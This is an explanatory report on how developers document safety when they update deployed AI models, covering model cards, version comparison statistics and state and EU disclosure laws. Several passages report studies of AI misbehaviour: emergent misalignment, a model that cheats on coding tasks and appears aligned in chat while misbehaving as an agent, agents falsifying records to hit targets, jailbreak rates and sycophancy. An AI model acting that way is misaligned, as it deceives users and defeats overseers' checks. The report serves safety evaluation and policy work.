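# Safety documentation for updates and new versions of deployed AI models

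## How deployed models change and which documents describe them

A model card, or system card, is a document in which an AI developer describes what a model can do, where it fails, how the developer tested it for safety and what safeguards surround it. A system card often covers a whole product, while a model card may cover only the model; this report calls both "cards". Developers usually publish a card around the time a model launches, then continue to change the model. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o without changing the model's name. Each update involved new training, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

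After an update like that, anyone who relies on a card needs to know whether it still describes the model in use. The developer has to decide whether to write a new card, add to the old one, or publish no safety document. Both questions depend first on what changed.

### What a developer can change

A language model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. A typical product combines the weights with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), filters, tools such as web search, and the software that runs the model on the developer's computers. Some products also have a router, which picks one of several models for each request. The developer can change any of these parts.

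| Change | What differs afterwards | New weights? |
|---|---|---|
| New initial training run | The model's basic knowledge and abilities | Yes |
| New post-training | Behaviour and added skills, on top of an existing model | Yes |
| Added tools or abilities | What the model can reach or produce | Sometimes |
| Altered safeguards | What the model refuses, or what filters around it block | Only if the developer retrains the model |
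| New system prompt | Tone, length, permitted topics | No |
| Different serving software or settings | How the computers run the model and how long it reasons | No |
| Routing between models | Which model answers a given request | No, but other weights may do the answering |

Most of the updates that keep a model's name come from post-training. OpenAI starts with a base model, which has already been through the large initial training run, and trains it on good answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. A developer can therefore produce a noticeably different model from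 the same base by changing the mix of signals. A new initial run replaces the base itself and changes basic facts about the model, such as the date at which its knowledge stops. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic's card for three models from March 2024, gives that date as August 2023.

That card also shows how a statement can go out of date without retraining. Anthropic wrote in it that the models did not currently search the web but were trained to use search tools if someone connected them. Turning on search in the company's chat app would have made the first statement false without changing the models' weights. Even a model with a date in its name can gain abilities. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Changelog* for software developers that the image model gpt-image-2-2026-04-21 could now produce transparent backgrounds.

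Some safeguards are trained into a model's weights, and others operate outside them. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant, the fast model in ChatGPT, in October 2025 to recognise signs of emotional distress and respond better to them, which changed the weights. The Claude 3 models also had safeguards outside the weights. Automated systems flagged prompts that broke the usage rules, then instructed the model to respond more cautiously or, in severe cases, blocked the response. If the developer makes such a filter stricter or looser, people get different answers even though the model hasn't changed.

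Past cases suggest that changes to a system prompt can noticeably affect a deployed model's behavior. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep the model's messages short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in results. A broader set of tests, run after users complained, included one on which two models each did 3% worse. Anthropic removed the line on April 20, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In a more public case in May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made what the company called an unauthorized change to the prompt of its chatbot Grok. The bot then kept bringing up "white genocide" on the social network X, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

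Serving software causes unintended changes. Users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers in August and early September 2025, and the company traced them to three separate infrastructure bugs, according to InfoQ (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how its systems encoded images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after releasing both models, and advised customers who send images to rerun their own tests. Changes to settings can also affect performance. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning and mistakenly did the same for users who had chosen the "Extended" setting. It corrected that mistake on February 4. Test scores in a card are measured with a particular amount of reasoning, so users on a lower setting may not get the same performance.

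When a system uses a router, it is no longer obvious what "the model" refers to. OpenAI described GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its expected complexity, the tools it needs and what the user has asked for. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, argues that this description deliberately makes the definition of a model unclear. The model that answers can also change. Before the October 2025 update, the router sent conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, and afterwards it sent them to the retrained GPT-5 Instant. From March 2026, paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking got answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

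### Versions, snapshots and aliases

A version is one particular set of weights, and two versions may share a product name. A checkpoint is a set of weights that the developer saves during training, and many checkpoints never leave the company. A snapshot is a version that the developer offers under its own fixed name, usually with a date in it, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is a name that the developer can point to a different version at any time. Customers who build software on a model can pin it, which means requesting a snapshot instead of the alias so that the version should stay the same.

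In an invented example, a company releases a model called Heron in January. It offers the snapshot heron-2025-01-15, points the alias "heron" to it, and publishes a card with its test results. In May the company retrains the model, picks the best of several checkpoints, releases it as heron-2025-05-20, and moves the alias to it. In September it does the same with heron-2025-09-08. A bank that pinned the January snapshot is still using the model that the card describes. A translation firm whose software requests "heron" has used three models without changing its code, and the card has results for only the first. People who use the Heron app have also been moved to each new model, and they may be unable to pin a snapshot.

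Real naming schemes are less regular than Heron's. Google sorts the names of its Gemini models into stable, preview, latest and experimental. A "latest" name is an alias that Google moves with every new release of that type of model. A stable name refers to one specific model, though Google says only that stable models "usually don't change". OpenAI's chat-latest is also an alias, although OpenAI calls it a snapshot in its notices. It follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026.

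A model ID without a date can be either an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot whose weights Anthropic does not update. Anthropic changed its ID scheme with the 4.6 generation and describes mistaking the new undated IDs for aliases as a common misconception.

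Product names in chat apps are an even less reliable guide to the underlying model, because a company may change the weights without changing the name, or give existing weights a new name. OpenAI changed the style and quality of GPT-5.5 Instant's answers in May 2026 and kept the name. When it launched o3-pro in June 2025, it said the product used the same underlying model as o3, set to think for longer, and referred readers to the o3 card for safety details.

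Pinning a model fixes its weights, but Anthropic warns that the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each next word from the model's probabilities) can all still change. It adds that if a previously stable model starts to behave differently, an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause.

### What a card contains, and the documents around it

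Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, introduced model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper presented at a conference on fairness in computing in January 2019. They were reacting to cases in which people discovered a system's faults only after it was in use, such as commercial face recognition software that failed to detect the face of the researcher Joy Buolamwini. They proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, the uses it was unsuited to, its training and test data, ethical considerations and caveats. The record would also give test results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group.

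Two of the proposed fields concern updates. The "model date" field records when the developer built the model. The "model version" field states which version the card covers and how it differs from earlier ones, so that readers can check whether they have the latest version and match known bugs to the right one. Mitchell and colleagues included an example card for a program that scores online comments for toxicity, with results for versions 1 and 5 side by side. Version 1 performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5, after work to reduce the bias, treated the terms more evenly. They concluded that developers should update the card with each new model release. They also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its writers' honesty, and wanted outside audits alongside it.

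Cards for today's large models follow the same basic idea but run longer than two pages. The Claude 3 card covers intended and prohibited uses, training data, safeguards against misuse, and long tables of results in mathematics, coding and other subjects. In the same document, Anthropic told readers that it regularly updates its models to versions hardened against newly identified risks.

The card also reports on catastrophic risks, and this part is based on a separate document, the safety framework. This is a developer's policy for models that might help someone cause severe harm, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It sets capability thresholds, requires tests at certain points to check whether a model has reached them, and links each threshold to safeguards. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches the "High"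 threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also matched levels of capability to required protections, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

A developer that updates a model can write an addendum to the existing model card instead of a whole new card. The addendum gives results for the new version and relies on the existing card for the rest. Anthropic flagged two addenda in dated notes on the front of the Claude 3 card. Readers have to read an addendum together with the original card and work out which of the older statements still apply.

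Release notes give much less detail. They are short, dated notices of product changes, usually without safety test results. OpenAI's entry for an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on March 16, 2026 is one sentence about a better tone in follow-ups and fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". In May 2025, the company said it published its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", which left smaller updates to release notes.

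A change log is a dated list of changes to a document, included in the document itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one that goes back to the first version of September 2023. A change log in a card lets readers see that a paragraph or table is newer than the rest. The term causes some confusion because OpenAI's Changelog page lists product changes, which makes it a set of release notes.

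Developers have used these documents in four main ways when updating a deployed model. Anthropic published an addendum for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. OpenAI published only release notes for the later versions of GPT-4o. Google revised a single card in place as it replaced the checkpoints of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In late 2025, OpenAI adopted the practice of publishing a separate card for each update, and these cards now fill much of its *Deployment safety* page.

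## Checking whether earlier safety results still hold after an update

An addendum works only if the older results it relies on still hold. Some tests are easy to repeat, because software sends the prompts and another model grades the answers. Others require outside experts and weeks of work. Developers therefore tend to repeat some tests after an update and rely on the earlier results for the rest.

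Whether developers can safely rely on an earlier safety result after an update depends mainly on what the test measured. A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it, for example whether it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A behaviour test measures how the model responds to requests, for example how often it refuses to give that guidance.

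### Carrying capability results forward

An old capability result is safest to reuse when it was far below the danger threshold. Suppose a company treats 80% on a biology test as a warning sign, and the version described in its model card scored 35%. Post-training meant to make the model's writing friendlier is very unlikely to raise that score by 45 points. If the earlier version had scored 76%, the same update could raise the score to 80%, so the company should rerun the test.

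Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025, required a comprehensive assessment if a model's results on automated tests in risky subjects improved at least as much as four times the training computation would normally improve them. Anthropic called this a fourfold increase in "effective compute". The policy also required the same assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and other methods of drawing out abilities. Anthropic counted this in calendar time because it could not measure the effect directly. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer ordered it.

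Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 from July 2026, leaves more to judgment. Under it, Anthropic publishes a new risk analysis when it deploys a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, but the policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

OpenAI relies more on repeating tests. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the models it covers to go through "scalable evaluations" before deployment, and some of these can help rule out that a model has reached a new capability threshold. A high score doesn't prove that it has, so OpenAI also draws on evidence such as tests by human experts. Where a scalable evaluation of this kind takes little effort to run, a developer has little reason to reuse the old result.

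Capability results can also go out of date even if the weights don't change. OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound, because better prompting and tools may later improve the model's performance. It also records foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a risk may no longer hold. A card could list such conditions for each result the developer expects to reuse, for instance that a cyberattack score assumes the model has no tool for running code.

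### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Results from behaviour tests rarely have this kind of margin. A model's refusals, tone and honesty come largely from post-training, so a single update can change them. For example, GPT-4o began flattering its users after an update in April 2025.

The best-known early evidence that safety results can change between versions comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, GPT-4's answer rate fell from 21% to 5%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%, so the March figures no longer described either model in June. With a popular jailbreak added (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June.

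The result that drew the most attention was about arithmetic. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and instructed it to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March snapshot to 51.1% for the June snapshot. The March snapshot followed the instruction, writing 638 characters on average, but the June snapshot usually answered with a single word.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that a study comparing GPT-4's March and June snapshots showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The first version of the study tested whether the snapshots could identify primes, but it used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite". Neither worked through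 the divisions, so their scores on the all-prime test reflected which answer they tended to guess.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the drop remained. The choice of numbers probably explains much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so many had obvious factors such as 2 or 5, which the March snapshot could spot. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30. The revised figures show that people who sent this prompt got worse answers in June, but the June snapshot might have done better with a different prompt.

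GPT-4's coding results depended heavily on the measure used. The share of its answers that ran as code without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed the extra text, they found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52% to 70%. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

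The objection is weaker for safety behaviour than for arithmetic, because a model that stops refusing harmful requests is less safe in use even if it is still able to refuse them.

### How training for one purpose changes other behaviour

Training that has nothing to do with safety can weaken refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage rules prohibited. The researchers gave the instructions to two models before and after fine-tuning them on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and the researchers counted how many received a 5.

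| Model and training data | Most harmful responses before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Safety worsened more consistently in the malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning categories than in others. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure from 31.8% to 21.8%, still about four times its starting value. These experiments imitate a customer adapting a finished model. A developer's own post-training usually includes far more safety data, so the figures are a poor guide to the effect of a typical update. They do show that an update's purpose doesn't justify skipping the refusal tests.

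In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a broader effect, which they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it sometimes gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, including wishes to harm people or take over the world. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they elicited interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

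Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping the training earlier avoided the effect in five of seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. The effect is still hard to predict because researchers dispute why such narrow training has such broad effects, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). So developers can't yet tell from their training data which behaviour tests are safe to skip.

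Rerunning only chat tests after an update can miss misbehavior that appears when a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. In a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more generally. Further safety training made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

### Safety across successive versions

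In comparisons of released models, newer ones are often safer, but not always. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios, with the same panel of AI judges. Each scenario gives an agent a target that it can't honestly reach. In one, a clinical trial needs 50 eligible patients and the records contain only 30, but the agent can edit the records. The rate of serious misconduct fell in five pairs and rose in four. It rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Of the nine changes, only these two were larger than chance would easily explain.

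*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports a similarly uneven pattern in Google's open Gemma models. Automated attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4, though three runs per model are too few to establish statistical significance.

Those models had new names, so users at least knew that something had changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested GPT-5 in October 2025 on conversations with a simulated user prone to delusions, and compared the results with an August test under the same model name. In August, harmful behaviours such as encouraging the delusion outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one. By October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results stayed roughly level between the two tests, so a difference in method is a less likely explanation. However, the comparison used only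 14 opening prompts.

### A procedure for comparing two versions

A developer, or an outside researcher with access to both versions, can check an update in five steps.

1. Fix the comparison version. This should normally be the version that the card describes. If customers have since moved to another version, test that one too.
2. Run the same tests on both versions, with the same settings and the same grader. Copying the old figures from the card is risky, because the grader or the serving software may have changed since. An identical grader will make many of the same mistakes on both versions, and these largely cancel out.
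3. Compare the results category by category as well as on average. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), attacks on newer GPT models succeeded 18% more often when they included images and 4% less often when they used only text.
4. Test whether each difference is larger than chance would produce.
5. Read the answers behind each regression. The cause may be a grading error or a change of format, as with GPT-4's code. If the regression is real, the developer can retrain the model, add a safeguard, or release the version and disclose the result.

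The settings in the second step need particular care because a change in behavior may appear under only some of them. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The test questions offered the model extra resources or influence, and the safe response was to decline. A model trained on 75% harmful answers scored 1.2 points below one trained only on correct answers when reasoning was on, which was within the noise, and 30.4 points below when reasoning was off. If users can shorten or disable reasoning, a developer needs results for those settings too.

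Kaplan also recommends running the same version twice and comparing the results. They will differ slightly because a model's answers vary, and the size of that difference shows how much of the apparent change between versions is noise.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose the old version gives safe answers to 98% of prompts and the new one to 96.5%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

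SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of safe answers, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts. Dividing the difference by the standard error gives z. By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as significant, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

| Prompts per version | Unsafe answers, old and new | Standard error | z | 95% interval for the fall |
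|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 and 7 | 1.63 points | 0.92 | −1.7 to 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 20 and 35 | 0.73 points | 2.05 | 0.1 to 2.9 points |

The same fall is significant with 1,000 prompts but far from significant with 200. Even with 1,000 prompts, the result is borderline. The formula is approximate when unsafe answers are rare, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value just above 0.05.

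The 200-prompt test found no significant difference, but it was too small to show whether the versions are equally safe. Its interval runs from a small improvement to a fall of 4.7 points, which would more than triple the rate of unsafe answers. To claim that nothing important changed, the developer should decide in advance how large a fall it could accept, say one point, and check that the interval excludes anything worse. Neither test in the table would meet a one-point limit.

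A developer can also calculate before testing how small a change a test can detect. The smallest change that a test will catch 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors, as Kaplan explains. That is 4.6 points with 200 prompts and 2 points with 1,000. Catching a 1.5-point fall 80% of the time would take roughly 1,900 prompts per version. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many prompts.

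All these figures assume independent prompts. Six rewordings of one question tend to get similar answers, so they provide less evidence than six different questions. Sending the same prompts to both versions allows a more sensitive test, which counts only the prompts where the verdict changed. Suppose that, of the 1,000 prompts, 15 get unsafe answers from both versions, five only from the old one and 20 only from the new one. Dividing the difference between 20 and five by the square root of their total, 25, gives a z of 3. This is much stronger evidence of a change than comparing the two overall rates would give.

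Testing many categories makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tests 20 independent categories at the 5% significance level and nothing has changed in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of categories, which here raises the required z-score to about 3. But a stricter threshold also makes real regressions easier to miss, and for severe harms a miss is worse than a false alarm.

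A better response to a suspicious category is to retest it with new prompts. Kaplan did this after a preliminary run showed a drop of about 18 points in one of seven categories. On new questions the drop was 12 points, which was still clearly real. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers choose a category because its first result was large.

### Small updates that add up

A developer that compares each version only with the one before it can miss a large change that builds up over several updates. Suppose a model starts at 98% safe answers and loses half a percentage point in each of six updates, with 1,000 prompts per test. No single step gives a z-score above 0.8, so every update passes, but the share of unsafe answers has risen from 2% to 5%. Comparing the first and last versions directly gives a z-score of about 3.7.

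To catch this, the developer needs a fixed version to compare against, usually the last one that went through the full set of tests. The developer should compare each new version with both that one and its immediate predecessor, because a comparison over a long span can miss changes in between. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked the gap between how often models write working code and how often they write secure code. For three Chinese developers' models, the gap widened in the middle versions and then narrowed, so comparing only the first and newest versions would have suggested steady progress.

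Capabilities can build up in the same way. Four updates that each increase effective compute 1.5-fold produce a combined gain of about fivefold, though none alone would reach the fourfold limit in Anthropic's 2025 policy. The fourth update would still have triggered a comprehensive assessment, because Anthropic measured the gain from the last model that had been through one. The six-month limit provided a second check.

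The 2026 policy is weaker on this point. Anthropic now compares a new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. Each new card can therefore raise the baseline, so a series of small gains might never require a separate analysis. The main protection is Anthropic's commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering every model it has deployed to the public.

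Comparisons over a long period also need tests that can still detect a change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card reports that recent models scored almost perfectly on the company's older test of prohibited content. The test no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety, so OpenAI introduced a harder set of prompts. After such a switch, the developer also has to run the fixed comparison version on the new test, so it needs to keep that version working even after customers have lost access to it.

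## What laws and voluntary commitments require when a model is updated

California and New York require developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a "substantially modified" version, but neither state defines that phrase. The European Union requires these developers to keep their existing documents current, though most of those documents go to regulators and business customers rather than the public.

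### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has extra duties.

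Post-training counts towards SB 53's limit of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a company trains a model with 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit, and later spends another 3 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.01 × 10²⁶, so the update makes it a frontier model and SB 53 applies to it for the first time.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Deploying means making the model available to third parties for use, copying, modification or combination with other software. Sharing it mainly for evaluation doesn't count. A trial that gives a new version to 5% of a product's users is probably a deployment, because the law sets no minimum number of users.

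Every frontier developer's report has to include:

- the company's website and a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output it supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework. Catastrophic risk here means a risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

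None of these items is a comparison with the previous version, so a developer could comply without explaining what it changed or disclosing that the new version refuses fewer harmful requests.

Under SB 53, a model card or system card that contains the required information counts as the report. The law doesn't mention addenda. An addendum that contains every required item should qualify, but one that relies on the original card for some items is riskier, because the law calls for a report "containing all" of them. Repeating those items would take a few lines. Release notes without a risk assessment would not be enough for a large developer.

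Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. If employees use a new version before its release, the state may therefore learn about its risks before the public does.

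Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer has to publish the basic report but faces no civil penalty under the law if it doesn't.

### The meaning of "substantially modified"

The California Legislature left companies to decide when a model has been "substantially modified" and did not define the phrase. Each large developer must describe in its published framework how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

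A company's own test is still enforceable, because a large developer that violates its framework can face the same penalty as one that fails to publish a report. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. This requirement makes it harder to loosen the test quietly just before an update.

Lawmakers could have taken a definition for SB 53 from AB 2013, a 2024 California law that requires developers to post information about their training data before they release a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one. AB 2013 defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. A court could apply that definition to SB 53, which would then cover many updates that developers now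 announce only in release notes. The court could instead conclude that lawmakers left the definition out because they wanted each company to set its own test.

The rest of SB 53 gives mixed guidance on what counts as a substantial modification. The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, which suggests that a modification is substantial when it could alter the risk assessment. But the basic report also covers languages, types of output and intended uses, so a model that gains speech output might count as substantially modified even if it is no more dangerous.

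SB 53 doesn't make any agency responsible for deciding what counts as "substantially modified". From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement doesn't cover "substantially modified".

Of the frameworks discussed here, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has the most specific criteria for when an update needs a new report. Meta plans one when a significant update involves a substantial increase in computing over the total used for the last version that had a report, when the model crosses a risk threshold, or when changes materially increase abilities relevant to its risk areas, such as cybersecurity. Its examples of such changes include new tools, software that lets the model work as an agent, and new types of input or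 output. Because Meta compares computing with the last version that had a report, several small updates can together trigger a new report. However, Meta qualifies the whole list with "as appropriate" and promises reports "in a timely manner", which is looser than SB 53's deadline.

OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, but the document contains no test for a substantial modification. The closest passages are a rule for updating OpenAI's EU reports and a statement that the company "may" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model. These passages do not appear to meet the requirement to describe how the company decides whether a modification is substantial.

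xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) is similarly flexible. The company commits to a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. Between those assessments, the release of an updated model is one of several events that may lead to smaller tests, which help xAI decide whether to update its report.

Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The changes that trigger a new risk analysis under the voluntary policy may therefore differ from those the company treats as substantial modifications under the law. Anthropic has also asked for a federal law requiring developers to update their system cards if models are "substantially modified". Its proposal doesn't define the phrase either.

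### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced most of the original text with provisions close to California's. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. The trigger and required contents for a transparency report are also the same, and a model card or system card can again serve as the report. The law applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)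 explains that a business that only builds applications on another company's model is not a frontier developer.

New York's law also leaves "substantially modified" undefined, but it is stricter about how companies explain their own tests. A framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the decision, while one in California must describe how the developer "approaches" it. A general statement that the company reviews updates case by case would be harder to defend in New York.

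New York can also fill the gap by regulation. The law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that may write implementing rules and consider additional publication requirements. That office could set a common test for modified models or require developers to list what changed since the last report.

Penalties for repeat violations are higher than California's. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and these reports are also exempt from public disclosure.

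Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it every two years, or sooner if the information in it materially changes. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so an ordinary model update wouldn't require a new one unless the office also asks for information about models.

### Federal law and a first complaint

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. When New York amended its law in March 2026, there was no federal legislation on frontier models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* lists the Trump administration's National Policy Framework for AI among the efforts to limit state regulation, but a policy proposal doesn't preempt state law. On July 9, 2026, National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) still treated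 the California duties as in force.

A February 2026 complaint shows how a dispute over an undefined term might go. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The model was the first that OpenAI placed in its "High" risk category for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

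OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and required those safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had set out this interpretation in the model's safety report. The company said its tests had found no such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on approximate tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

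California's Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The complaint was about safeguards, not a missing report for an update, so it didn't address what "substantially modified" means. But the same argument could arise over that phrase if a company explains its criteria only after someone asks why an update has no card.

### The European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, including the results of their evaluations, and keep it up to date. They must give it on request to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, or to national authorities. They must also keep separate information up to date for businesses that build on the model. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training content.

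These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers followed a year later. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

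Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its large initial training run, and all later development by the same provider counts as part of that model, even after release. Post-training by that provider therefore doesn't create a new model in the EU, however much it changes the model's behaviour, but the provider has to keep the documentation current throughout the model's life. As a guide, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if its modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

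The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, gives more detail. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories of the transparency chapter commit to revising their documentation to cover updated versions of the same model and to keeping the old documentation for ten years after the model first went on the market.

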